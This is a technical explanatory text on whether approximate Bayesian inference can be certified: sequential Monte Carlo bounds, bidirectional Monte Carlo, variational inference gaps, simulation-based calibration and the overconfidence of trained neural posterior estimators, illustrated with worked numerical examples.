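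In the two-mode example, suppose the particles start from a uniform distribution between −10 and 30. Four tempering stages are enough to keep B at 2. The small mode's share falls from about half to 1 per cent, so μ is 0.01. To estimate the probability of harm to within half a percentage point, the theorem requires about 10^15 particles. A run with 10,000 particles would typically give an answer between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, so the method works here, but the guarantee is far too conservative to use.

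The theorem also assumes that the user knows μ. A user who knows of only one mode would set μ to 1, and if all the particles start near zero, resampling can only copy existing particles. Narrow modes can also make the bound very large. In the 35-dimensional mixture described earlier, with one curve half as wide as the other, the narrow mode's share at high temperature is about 3 × 10^-11, so the bound exceeds 10^21 particles.

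### Two uses from 2026

*Reducing Complexity of Pseudo-Marginal Sequential Monte Carlo via Hierarchical Tempering* (Martínek, Hofstadler and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where computing the likelihood requires a slow, random simulation. Its sampler uses crude simulations in the early tempering stages and accurate ones later. If the accuracy doubles at each of 20 stages, the paper's theory predicts about a tenfold reduction in computation with the same error guarantee. In a medical imaging problem, the sampler cut the running time from 4.6 days to 7.7 hours, a factor of 14.3, with no increase in the numerically estimated error.

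The guarantee by Martínek and colleagues extends the theorem by Marion and colleagues and has similar conditions, including a limit on the weights and a spectral gap for every stage. It also requires the error from the random simulation to shrink in proportion to its accuracy. Martínek and colleagues verify the conditions for one class of problems with bounded parameters, but for other problems a user would have to prove them.

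*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens (words or parts of words), and a large target model accepts or rejects them so that the output has exactly the target model's distribution. The paper's method instead keeps several drafts, weights each by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and resamples. With a 70-billion-parameter target model, it was 2.36 times as fast as an optimised version of speculative decoding. Accuracy on the paper's benchmarks stayed within 3 per cent of the target model's.

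A theorem bounds the mean squared error of one round of drafting by a constant times (1 + χ²)/N, where χ² now compares the two models' distributions over a block of tokens. The theorem doesn't give the constant, and χ² is unknown. In a simplified model with independent tokens, the effective share shrinks exponentially with the length of the draft. If χ² were 0.1 per token, the effective share for a 16-token draft would be about 22 per cent, so eight drafts would give fewer than two effective samples.

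A complete answer takes many rounds, but Emara and colleagues leave the error over several rounds to future work. Resampling makes the drafts depend on one another, and after enough rounds they may all descend from a single early draft. Benchmark accuracy can't replace a bound, because it may barely change if the method omits a rare kind of answer that the small model almost never proposes.

### How errors build up over repeated updates

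A system that learns from a stream of data often uses each approximate posterior as the prior for the next update. Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, divide the resulting error into two parts. One is the old error after exact updating, and the other is the new error from approximating the latest update. For a fixed hidden quantity, they prove that in total variation distance

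error after the update ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the highest likelihood that any hidden value gives the new data, divided by the evidence for those data. The evidence is an average of the likelihood, so K is never below 1. If K is 2 and each update adds a new error of 0.01, the bound passes 1, the largest possible distance, at the seventh update.

The true error can shrink while this bound grows. In the alarm case, suppose the user's prior probability of a fault is 0.11 instead of 0.10. After one alarm, the error is 0.024 and the bound is 0.064. If the sensor checks the same machine again and sounds a second alarm, the error falls to 0.003 but the bound rises to 0.097. Wang and Gorodetsky give conditions under which new data reduce the error.

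In other cases the bound is exact. Suppose that in the two-mode example, new data arrive that are 10,000 times as likely if the hidden quantity is near 20 as if it is near 0. The true probability of harm jumps from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, while a user who started with N(0,1) still considers harm practically impossible. The error therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.99, which equals the bound because K is 99.

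That value of K depends on the evidence under the exact previous posterior, which the user doesn't have. Wang and Gorodetsky also give bounds that use the approximate posteriors instead, and they describe these bounds as computable in many practical applications. In this example, K for the second set is about 10,000, so the bound is 100, which is valid but useless. More importantly, both sets of bounds require the new error at every update. The formulas can combine certified bounds for each update into a bound for the whole series, but they don't supply the individual bounds.

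### Bounding the normalising constant from both sides

Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo also estimate Z, and the plain (not self-normalised) estimate is correct on average. Since the estimate is never negative, the probability that it exceeds twice Z is at most one half. Half the lowest of five independent estimates is therefore a lower bound on Z with about 97 per cent confidence. The bound holds for any model and data, even if the sampler misses most of the posterior. An upper bound is harder, because a mode the sampler missed could make Z larger.

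Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the Marginal Likelihood Using Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed how to get an upper bound on the marginal likelihood Z when the data are simulated. They draw a hidden value from the prior and simulate data from it. Given those data, the hidden value is an exact draw from the posterior. Running the sampler's stages backwards from this draw gives an estimate of 1/Z that is correct on average. The inverse of this estimate, multiplied by a chosen factor, is an upper bound on Z with high probability.

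In the alarm case, the likelihood of a single draw from the prior estimates Z, and its logarithm averages −2.72. The inverse likelihood of a single draw from the posterior estimates 1/Z, and the log-likelihood of that draw averages −1.22. The true log Z, −2.08, lies between the two averages. Adding stages or particles narrows the gap. *Measuring the Reliability of MCMC Inference with Bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) showed that the average gap also bounds the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the posterior, in both directions.

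The two bounds can still meet at a slightly wrong value. With N(0,1) as the proposal in the two-mode example, an exact draw falls in the large mode 99 per cent of the time, and both estimates are then 0.99 × Z, so the gap is zero. In the other 1 per cent of cases, the draw is near 20 and the gap in log Z is around 195. If the model regularly produced posteriors like this one, 300 simulated data sets would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the problem, even if the user did not know about the second mode.

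With real data, the user has no exact posterior draw to start from, so only the lower bound is available. Grosse, Ancha and Roy therefore fit the model to the real data first and simulate new data from the fitted model. This tests the sampler on similar problems, but the posterior for the real data may have a mode that the posteriors for the simulated data lack.

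## What does the objective of variational inference say about its error?

Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior by maximising a lower bound on log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. The error of the fit, measured as a KL divergence, equals log Z minus the bound. Users can compute the bound but rarely know log Z, so they can tell which of two fits is better but usually not how large either error is.

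### The evidence lower bound

Let p be the posterior and q the approximation. The *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) is the average, under q, of log(prior × likelihood) − log q. Since prior times likelihood equals Z times p, this average works out as

ELBO = log Z − KL(q, p),

where KL(q, p) is the KL divergence with the average taken under q. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log Z. The difference between them, KL(q, p), is the *gap*.

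In the alarm case, suppose q gives each state a probability of 0.5. The ELBO is then 0.5 × log(0.08/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.045/0.5), or −2.120. Since log Z is log 0.125, or −2.079, the gap is 0.041.

A user who doesn't know Z can't judge the fit from the ELBO of −2.120. The ELBO also depends on units. Recording a measured distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its probability density by 100, which lowers the ELBO by 4.6 without changing the fit. But log Z is the same for every q, so it cancels when two fits are compared. Li, Golub and Lu (2026) point out in *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* that the difference between two fits' ELBOs is exactly the difference between their KL divergences.

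In the two-mode example, suppose Z is 1. The ELBO of N(0,1) is then log 0.99, or −0.010, so the gap is 0.010. If we delete the small mode from the model, Z falls to 0.99 and N(0,1) becomes a perfect fit, but the ELBO stays the same to more than twenty decimal places.

### What a known gap would guarantee

By *Pinsker's inequality*, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. In the alarm case the bound is 0.143 and the true distance is 0.14. In the two-mode example the bound is 0.071 and the true distance is 0.01.

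A sharper limit applies to a single event. If the event has practically no probability under the approximation, its posterior probability is at most 1 − e^(−gap). With a gap of 0.010, that limit is 1 per cent, which equals the probability of harm in the two-mode example. Ruling out a probability above one in a thousand would require a gap of at most about 0.001. Huggins and colleagues note that gaps in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500. At a gap of 1, the limit is already 63 per cent.

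The gap is small in the two-mode example because it is averaged under q, which puts almost no probability near 20. The divergence averaged under the posterior is 1.94. Adding a second component at 20 with weight 0.01 would make the fit exact, but it would raise the ELBO by only 0.010, which an optimiser working with noisy estimates could easily miss.

Even a small gap does not limit the error in a mean. If the small mode were at 2,000 instead of 20, the gap would still be 0.010, but the error in the mean would grow from 0.2 to 20. The error can also be arbitrarily large when both distributions have a single peak. Huggins and colleagues construct pairs of such distributions with a divergence below 0.9 whose means differ by any chosen number of posterior standard deviations.

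### Why factorised approximations understate variance

A *factorised*, or mean-field, approximation treats the hidden quantities as independent. This keeps the computation manageable when there are many of them. If the posterior is a bell curve with covariance matrix Σ, the factorised bell curve with the highest ELBO has the right means, but it gives quantity i a variance of

1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

This is the variance that quantity i would have if all the others were known. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that this variance never exceeds the true variance, and that it is too small for at least one quantity whenever any of the quantities are correlated.

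For two quantities with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula gives a fitted variance of 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9 the fitted variance is 0.19, so a nominal 95 per cent interval contains about 61 per cent of the posterior probability. The posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge. A wider factorised distribution would put probability on either side of the ridge, where the posterior density is very low, and this would greatly increase KL(q, p).

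The gap can be a poor guide to the error in the fitted variances. For 100 quantities with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the gap is only 1.8, or 0.018 per quantity, yet every fitted variance is about half the true one. For posteriors that aren't bell curves, Margossian and Saul found that factorised fits understated the variance on average, though not for every quantity.

Changing the objective changes which quantities the approximation gets wrong. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that when quantities are correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, or the determinant of Σ, which measures the overall spread. For bell curves, minimising KL(q, p) matches the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. Minimising the divergence averaged under the posterior matches the variances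 but makes the determinant too large. In the example with correlation 0.9, it would be 1 instead of 0.19.

### Bounding the evidence from above

A user who also had an upper bound on log Z could bound the gap. *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (Dieng, Tran and colleagues, 2016) provides one, called the CUBO. It is half the logarithm of the average, under q, of (prior × likelihood / q)². In the alarm case the CUBO is −2.042, so log Z lies between −2.120 and −2.042, and the gap is at most 0.078.

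Huggins and colleagues built a procedure on these two bounds:

1. Fit one approximation by minimising the CUBO, using a family with heavier tails than a bell curve so that the average is finite.
2. Fit another by maximising the ELBO.
3. Compute D = 2 × (CUBO − ELBO). This is an upper limit on log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of the importance weight for the first fit.
4. Conclude that the Wasserstein distance W₂ is at most C × (e^D − 1)^(1/4), where C measures the spread of the first fit.

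The distance in step 4 limits the errors in means and standard deviations. The table shows results for two models. The first, "eight schools", estimates the effect of a treatment in each of eight schools, and its reference values come from long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs. Its second row uses an equivalent form of the model with weaker dependence between the parameters. The second model is a regression with two coefficients and 25 observations. The last column gives the posterior's overall scale, roughly its largest standard deviation in any direction.

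| Model and fit | Bound on W₂ | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, original form | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Eight schools, rewritten | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| Regression, factorised | 8.4 | under 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Regression, full covariance | 0.39 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.93 |

Only the last bound is smaller than the posterior's scale. The bounds did reveal a problem with the factorised regression fit, which missed a strong correlation between the coefficients, even though its k-hat of 0.34 suggested the fit was good.

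These bounds are certified only if the CUBO is, but users estimate the CUBO from draws. Dieng and colleagues warn that the logarithm of a sample average may fall below the true CUBO, and so may not be an upper bound. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, show that the estimate tends to be too low, because most samples miss the rare draws with enormous weights. In their simulations, even a million draws could give an average far below the true average. KL(q, p) depends only on the logarithm of the weights, so it is much easier to estimate, but it is much less sensitive to regions that q misses.

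In the two-mode example with N(0,1) as the approximation, the exact CUBO is about 195, but a sample of any feasible size gives an estimate of −0.010, the same as the ELBO. D is then zero, so the procedure certifies a perfect fit. The heavier-tailed family that Huggins and colleagues recommend wouldn't help if it were centred at 0 with scale 1, because only about one draw in a trillion would exceed 10.

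Huggins and colleagues suggest converting the estimates into high-probability bounds with standard inequalities, but these inequalities require a proved limit on the weights or their variability. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026), a paper on neural codes trained with a variational objective, has a stricter standard for its own certificate, under which the gap must be exact, enumerated, or computed by numerical integration with an explicit error bound. It treats a difference between two variational bounds only as a diagnostic. The upper bound on Z from Grosse and colleagues, described earlier, works only for simulated data.

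For some models, theory can supply the missing upper bound. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of factorised fits and on log Z for one model of topics in documents and one of communities in networks. These bounds hold for finite data, even when the model is wrong.

The log-Sobolev inequality gives a more general bound for posteriors that are strongly log-concave with constant m. The gap is at most 1/(2m) times the average, under q, of the squared difference between the scores of q and p. Users can estimate this average without knowing Z. For two quantities with variance 1 and correlation 0.1, the best factorised fit has a gap of 0.005 and the bound is 0.011. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.83 and the bound is 8.1, which is too large to be useful. Users can certify a good fit this way for a posterior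 such as the logistic regression described earlier, but the bound doesn't apply to the two-mode example.

### Exact means and correlations from symmetry

A poor approximation can still get some summaries of the posterior exactly right. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2024) shows this for a log-concave posterior that is symmetric about a point, meaning that its density is the same at equal distances on opposite sides. If the approximating family is symmetric too, the fit with the highest ELBO has exactly the right mean, even if it is factorised or its tails have the wrong shape. When the approximation is centred on the point of symmetry, contributions to the ELBO's slope from opposite sides cancel, so the slope is zero. Log-concavity ensures that no other centre gives a higher ELBO.

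If the posterior's contours are also ellipses, a fit with a full covariance matrix recovers every correlation. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Even and Elliptical Symmetry* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) extends the results to elliptical posteriors that have a single peak but aren't log-concave, and to posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their quantities. None of these theorems covers the variances, which can all be wrong by the same factor, of any size.

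The single-peak condition is essential. For an equal mixture of N(−10,1) and N(10,1), the true mean is 0, but a fitted bell curve centers on one of the two peaks. The gap is then log 2, or about 0.69, and the mean is wrong by 10.

To use these theorems as a certificate, a user would have to prove that the posterior is symmetric. A normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior, but then the exact answer is available. A symmetric prior and a symmetric likelihood with different centres don't generally give a symmetric posterior. Margossian and Saul found that a logistic regression posterior was symmetric with no data, clearly skewed with four observations and nearly symmetric with 128.

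They measured symmetry by taking posterior draws from a long Markov chain run, reflecting each draw through the estimated mean, and comparing the log densities of the two points. This check needs the trustworthy posterior sample that variational inference was meant to replace. In the two-mode example, draws from a chain that starts near zero would pass the check almost perfectly, because the log densities at any two opposite points within 4 units of zero differ by less than 10^-50.

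Approximate symmetry doesn't yet give an error bound either. Two of Margossian and Saul's test posteriors had nearly the same measured asymmetry, 0.50 and 0.54, but the scaled errors in the estimates of their means were 0.004 and 0.26. Margossian, Rankin and Saul say their proof techniques don't immediately extend to bounds for nearly symmetric posteriors.

### Does it help to prove that the optimiser converges?

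Most software uses *black-box* variational inference, which estimates the slope of the ELBO from random draws and so needs no model-specific formulas. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference*, gave the first convergence proof for a widely used version without simplifying the algorithm. The proof covers smooth posteriors, whether or not they are strongly log-concave. *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference* (2025) examines how the speed of convergence depends on the number of dimensions for factorised fits.

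For log-concave posteriors and the usual Gaussian families, the ELBO has no local peaks lower than the global one, so an optimiser that converges finds the best fit. Without log-concavity, the optimiser may stop at a lower peak. In the two-mode example, an optimiser that starts near 20 converges to N(20,1), which gives harm a probability of almost 1. The ELBO of this fit is 4.6 lower than that of N(0,1), so a user who had both fits would know to prefer N(0,1), but a user who had only the first would see just an optimiser that had converged normally.

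Li and colleagues use mixtures of factorised distributions to capture several explanations at once when deciding which variables predict an outcome. If two variables are close substitutes, the posterior may give probability 1/2 to including only the first and 1/2 to including only the second. A factorised fit that includes each variable with probability 1/2 gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including both variables and neither variable. A mixture of two factorised distributions can represent this posterior exactly.

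Li and colleagues' algorithm adds components one at a time, up to ten, and it improved the objective on all 550 simulated data sets. Because 250 of these had only ten variables, they could compute the exact posterior for those by going through all 1,024 combinations. In the hardest of these cases, with two groups of three variables correlated at 0.99 within each group, the KL divergence fell by 21 per cent on average. But the total variation distance from the exact posterior over which of the six variables mattered was still 0.65. The improvement in the objective did not show how much error remained.

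Li and colleagues divide that error into two parts, the gap of the best mixture in the family and the additional gap of the fitted mixture. Bounding the second part requires a limit on the numerical error of the objective across the whole family and proof that the fit is close to the global optimum. They state that local convergence and a finite number of validation checks don't certify either requirement. The first part depends on the unknown evidence. They prove that using K components instead of one can reduce the best achievable gap by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten components. If the best factorised fit has a gap of 50, no ten-component mixture can have a gap below 47.7.

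## Does passing simulation-based calibration mean the posterior is right?

*Simulation-based calibration*, like bidirectional Monte Carlo, relies on the fact that when users simulate the data, the hidden value that produced them is an exact draw from the posterior. It tests an inference algorithm by simulating many data sets and checking whether the true values look like typical draws from the algorithm's posteriors. A clear failure means something is wrong with the algorithm or the code. A pass is weaker evidence, because the test averages over all the data sets the model can generate and examines only the quantities the user picks.

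### The procedure and its proof

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out the standard version:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Run the algorithm on those data to get M independent draws.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This count, between 0 and M, is the *rank*.
5. Repeat for many simulated data sets and test whether all ranks are equally common.

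Steps 1 and 2 produce each pair of true value and data with probability equal to the prior times the likelihood. This product equals the evidence times the posterior, so given the data, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the algorithm also samples from the exact posterior, the true value and the algorithm's M draws are M + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The true value is therefore equally likely to have any rank among them, with probability 1/(M + 1) for each.

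The pattern of ranks can show what is wrong. Too many very low and very high ranks mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many middle ranks mean they are too wide. In a typical application, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses 1,000 simulated data sets with 500 draws each and ranks every parameter separately.

### An algorithm that ignores the data

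Suppose an algorithm for the alarm case always returns the prior, a 10 per cent probability of a fault. The right answer is 64 per cent after an alarm and 2.3 per cent without one. But the true state and the algorithm's draws all come from the prior, so the proof above still applies and the ranks are uniform. With one draw per data set, the true state is "fault" and the draw "no fault" 9 per cent of the time, and the reverse also happens 9 per cent of the time. (When the two are equal, the user breaks the tie at random.)

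An algorithm that returns the prior passes simulation-based calibration if the user ranks only functions of the parameters, but it can fail if the user also ranks *test quantities* that depend on the data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far in warning that returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, recommend including data-dependent quantities, especially the likelihood. In the alarm case, the true state has a higher likelihood than the algorithm's draw 15.75 per cent of the time and a lower one only 2.25 per cent of the time. These percentages would be equal under exact inference, so enough simulations would reveal the error.

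### Which quantities catch which faults

Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with a known posterior. The model has two unknown means, with standard normal priors and a correlation of 0.8, and three observations of the pair. They deliberately introduced faults and ranked the two means, their sum, difference and product, the joint likelihood of all the data, and the likelihood of each of the first two observations.

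| Fault | What passed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Everything that depends on the means alone | All the likelihoods, after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores the first of 3 observations | The likelihood of the second observation | The joint likelihood and the likelihood of the first observation, after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores the first of 20 observations | The joint likelihood, nearly: the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations | The likelihood of the first observation, fairly quickly |
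| Loses the correlation between the means | Each mean on its own | The joint likelihood first, then the sum, difference and product |

Ignoring one observation in 20 is hard to detect because it increases the posterior variance by only 5 per cent. The last fault resembles the error in factorised variational inference, which also loses correlations. But at a correlation of 0.8, the best factorised fit would shrink each variance to 36 per cent of its true value, so the ranks of the individual means would reveal the error.

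The joint likelihood isn't always the most sensitive quantity. Modrák and colleagues also checked three ways of coding a list of four probabilities in increasing order, one of which had an exponent that was off by one. The ranks of the smallest probability and of the prior density exposed the error quickly, but those of the likelihood did not. The error biased the answers only slightly, so an informal check would probably have missed it. Ranking more quantities catches more faults but raises more false alarms. With 20 independent quantities, each tested at the 5 per cent level, a correct algorithm would fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time.

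### Errors that cancel

An algorithm's errors on different data sets can cancel even when it uses the data, just as they do when it returns the prior. Modrák and colleagues built an algorithm whose posteriors are too high when the average observation is positive and too low when it is negative. Three in four true values fall in the lower half of the draws in the first case, and one in four in the second. Over all data sets, the ranks of each mean are exactly uniform. Ranking the absolute value of the mean reveals the error, because it turns some of the low ranks into high ones, so the errors add up instead of canceling. Modrák and colleagues had to design this example carefully and could not find a plausible mistake that would produce anything like it.

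They also prove that cancellation is impossible for one test quantity, the exact posterior density divided by the density that the algorithm returns. This ratio is the importance weight from the section on importance sampling. With unlimited simulations and draws, an algorithm passes the test on this ratio if and only if its posterior is exact for practically every data set the model can generate. The exact posterior puts more probability than the algorithm does wherever the ratio is above 1, so if the two posteriors differ, true values tend to have higher ratios than the algorithm's draws. This tendency has the same direction for every data set, so errors on different data sets cannot cancel.

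Modrák and colleagues call this quantity impractical because it requires the exact posterior density. But they also prove that rescaling a quantity separately for each data set leaves the ranks unchanged, so the unknown normalising constant doesn't matter. A user of variational inference could therefore rank prior times likelihood divided by the fitted density. This doesn't work for MCMC, because the distribution of a finite chain's output almost never has a usable formula. It also doesn't work for the many simulators that have no computable likelihood.

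Even this test can miss a fault if the user has too few draws or simulations. Suppose every simulated data set gives a posterior like the two-mode example, and the algorithm always returns N(0,1). The density ratio increases with the hidden quantity, so ranking either one gives the same result. About 1 per cent of the true values are near 20, above every draw. With 99 draws per data set and 1,000 simulations, about 20 true values would have the top rank, compared with 10 under exact inference, and this difference is easy to overlook. With 9,999 draws, about 10 would have the top rank, compared with an average of 0.1 under exact inference. The check could therefore find a mode that R-hat would miss, provided such posteriors are common among the simulated data sets.

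### Failures too rare to show

Suppose the algorithm fails completely on one data set in 1,000 and is exact on the rest. The probability that 1,000 simulations include no failing data set is 0.999^1000, about 0.37. The probability that they include at most two failing data sets is about 0.92, and one or two unusual ranks among 1,000 look like ordinary variation.

Running more simulations improves detection only slowly. Failures this rare can change the share of ranks below any given point by at most 0.001. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, would need about 1.8 million simulations to detect a change that small. At a minute each, they would take three and a half years. If each simulation used 99 posterior draws and every failure put the true value above all of them, a test of the top rank alone would need about 40,000 simulations, but the user would have to know to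 test that rank.

This dilution matters if the observed data are of the kind on which the algorithm fails, because the user then has a completely wrong posterior even though the algorithm passed the test. The software paper *GenSBI* (2026) warns that global checks of this kind cannot guarantee correctness for any specific observation.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) tests an ordinary statistical model in which 50 groups have five observations each and the group means vary around an overall mean. The model has two equivalent versions, one that samples the group means and one that samples their scaled distances from the overall mean. The first is hard to sample when the groups are similar and the data are noisy, and the second when the groups differ widely and the data are precise. Both versions passed simulation-based calibration with 500 data sets simulated from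 the prior. But when Säilynoja and colleagues focused the check on one data set of each kind, the version unsuited to that data set failed.

The sampler's standard diagnostics had already given warnings in this example, including in 12 per cent of the first version's simulations from the prior. Those warnings contained information that averaging the ranks had removed.

### Checks centred on the observed data

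The focused check, *posterior simulation-based calibration*, uses the posterior for the observed data as a new prior. The user draws a value from that posterior, simulates new data using that value, runs the algorithm on the observed and new data together, and ranks the value among the resulting posterior draws. If inference is exact throughout, the same proof shows that the ranks are uniform.

Each repetition requires a new run of the algorithm, often on twice as much data. Checking around the observed data can still be quicker than the standard check, because the prior may generate strange data sets that are slow to fit. For a model of hare and lynx populations, Säilynoja and colleagues needed 6.5 hours for 250 simulations from the prior but 2.5 hours for 500 around the observed data. Only the simulations from the prior suggested a problem, so it probably concerned data unlike those observed.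 With a trained neural network, the whole check can take seconds. In a test on brain and behaviour data, one such network passed the standard check but failed badly around both real data sets.

However, the starting values come from the algorithm under test. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased algorithm is very unlikely to remain consistent when given more data, though they accept that the check can miss a problem in a region of small posterior probability. An algorithm that misses a mode does remain consistent. In the two-mode example, an algorithm that returns N(0,1) produces starting values near zero. Suppose the new data are a measurement of the hidden quantity with standard normal noise. The measurement will also be near zero, which makes the mode at 20 practically impossible, so an algorithm that explores only the region near zero now gives an almost exact answer. The ranks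 are uniform however many times the user repeats the check, but the approximation still omits 1 per cent of the original posterior's probability.

*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) addresses a milder form of this problem. If a posterior is too narrow, a check centred on it rarely covers the nearby values that the posterior wrongly leaves out. Picchini therefore draws the starting values from a widened version of the posterior, with standard deviations up to twice as large, and treats that version as the prior. For each width, the method fits one approximation using 2,000 simulations and reuses it on 2,000 more, so it doesn't have to be refitted for each simulated data set.

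On ten data sets from an epidemic model, the approximation passed for eight without widening, for six at every width up to 1.5 times the original, and for none at twice the original. Picchini points out that a wide check can average a central failure with a larger region where inference works, so a pass at a larger width doesn't cancel a failure at a smaller one. Widening also doesn't reach distant modes. In the two-mode example, if the standard deviation of N(0,1) were doubled, 2,000 starting values would have only a 0.06 per cent chance of including one above 10.

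*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) goes further and uses simulations to adjust the intervals so that they are roughly calibrated.

### What a pass allows a user to conclude

Suppose a user runs 1,000 simulations from the prior, and the algorithm's 90 per cent intervals for some quantity contain the true value in 900 of them. The user can state, with 95 per cent confidence, that such intervals contain the true value for 88 to 92 per cent of the data sets the model generates. With 10,000 simulations and the same success rate, the range narrows to between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent. Researchers who train neural estimators use a similar average, called expected coverage.

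This statement covers only the quantity that the user ranked. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, accordingly treats its uniform ranks from 999 simulations as strong evidence against many coding and sampling faults, and as support for the intervals for each parameter separately. The ranks did not reveal that the data only weakly constrain two of the parameters jointly. An exact posterior can also be wide, so this is not an inference error. The check also can't detect misspecification, because every data set it uses is simulated from the model.

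The result for 1,000 simulations is compatible with an algorithm whose intervals have the correct 90 per cent coverage on 98 per cent of data sets and always miss the true value on the other 2 per cent. Its average coverage would be 88.2 per cent. If the model is correct, a user who hasn't yet collected data can expect the algorithm's interval to contain the true value with a probability of about 0.9. That probability may no longer apply once the user has the data, because the check doesn't show whether the data set is among the 2 per cent.

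## Why are trained posterior estimators often overconfident?

Trained posterior estimators are the neural networks used in amortised inference. Training minimises the average error over data sets that the model can generate, so it does not guarantee a small error for the one data set a user has observed. The number of simulations is also limited, and a flexible network trained on too few tends to return posteriors that are too narrow. Several remedies improve the average result, but none bounds the error for a single data set.

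### What the network learns

The training set consists of simulated pairs, each a hidden value θ from the prior and the data x it produced. Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024), describes three main ways to use the pairs:

- *Neural posterior estimation* trains a network to turn x directly into a distribution over θ.
- *Neural likelihood estimation* trains a network to predict the distribution of x from θ. The user then runs MCMC or variational inference with the learned likelihood, which can add errors of its own.
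- *Neural ratio estimation* trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, in which θ and x come from different simulations. If d is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to a pair being real, then d/(1 − d) is the likelihood divided by the evidence. Multiplying this by the prior gives the posterior.

A fault with an alarm makes up 0.08 of the real pairs and 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 of the shuffled ones. A perfect classifier therefore gives d = 0.08/0.0925, or 0.865. The ratio d/(1 − d) is 6.4, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.1 gives a posterior fault probability of 0.64.

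### What the training loss guarantees

Let q(θ | x) be the network's posterior. Neural posterior estimation minimises

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) over the N simulated pairs.

Each θᵢ is a draw from the exact posterior given xᵢ. With unlimited simulations, the loss therefore equals the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to q, plus a term that is the same for every network. This divergence averages over the posterior, so it penalises a missing mode much more heavily than the usual variational inference objective does.

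The constant is usually unknown, so the loss doesn't show how large the average divergence is. In the alarm case, a perfect network has a loss of 0.177, but a user couldn't tell from this number that no further improvement was possible.

Even if we knew the average divergence, we would know little about the divergence for any one data set. If the average were 0.001, at most 1 per cent of simulated data sets could have a divergence above 0.1, but the observed data might be among them. If one data set in 2,000 had a posterior like the two-mode example and the network returned N(0,1) for it, that failure would add only about 0.001 to the average.

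A network with a better loss isn't always better calibrated. Delaunoy trained networks on 10,000 simulations of a falling feather to infer gravity and air resistance. Posterior estimation gave the true values a higher average log density than ratio estimation did (1.55 against 0.90). But simulation-based calibration clearly rejected the posteriors from posterior estimation (p = 0.00003) and not those from ratio estimation (p = 0.22).

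### Why too few simulations make posteriors too narrow

In practice, the network minimises the loss on a finite set of pairs. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, explains that ever higher density at the training values keeps lowering this loss, and that typical networks are flexible enough to produce it.

The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Suppose a user fits 50 coefficients to 100 simulations and uses the average squared error on those simulations as the posterior variance. That average is only about half the noise variance, because the coefficients partly fit the noise, while the average squared error on new data is about twice the noise variance. The user's 95 per cent intervals therefore contain the true value only about 67 per cent of the time.

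Stopping training early can prevent the worst cases, but Regier finds that the variances are by then already overfitted while the means are still underfitted. Regier proposes cross-fitting, which splits the simulations into parts and predicts the posterior mean for each part with a network trained on the others. A second network then learns the spread from the errors in those predictions. In tests on synthetic data and a cosmology problem, cross-fitting increased the log-likelihood of new data and typically improved calibration.

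### Expected coverage

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) showed how widespread overconfidence was in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* They measured *expected coverage*, which is how often a network's regions contain the true value, averaged over simulated data sets. Their 95 per cent region was the smallest one that holds 95 per cent of the network's posterior. An estimator is *overconfident* if such regions contain the true value less than 95 per cent of the time, and *conservative* otherwise. Measuring expected coverage is a form of the rank-based calibration described in the previous section. They argue that scientists should prefer conservative estimators, because wrongly excluding a plausible value does more harm than failing to exclude an implausible one.

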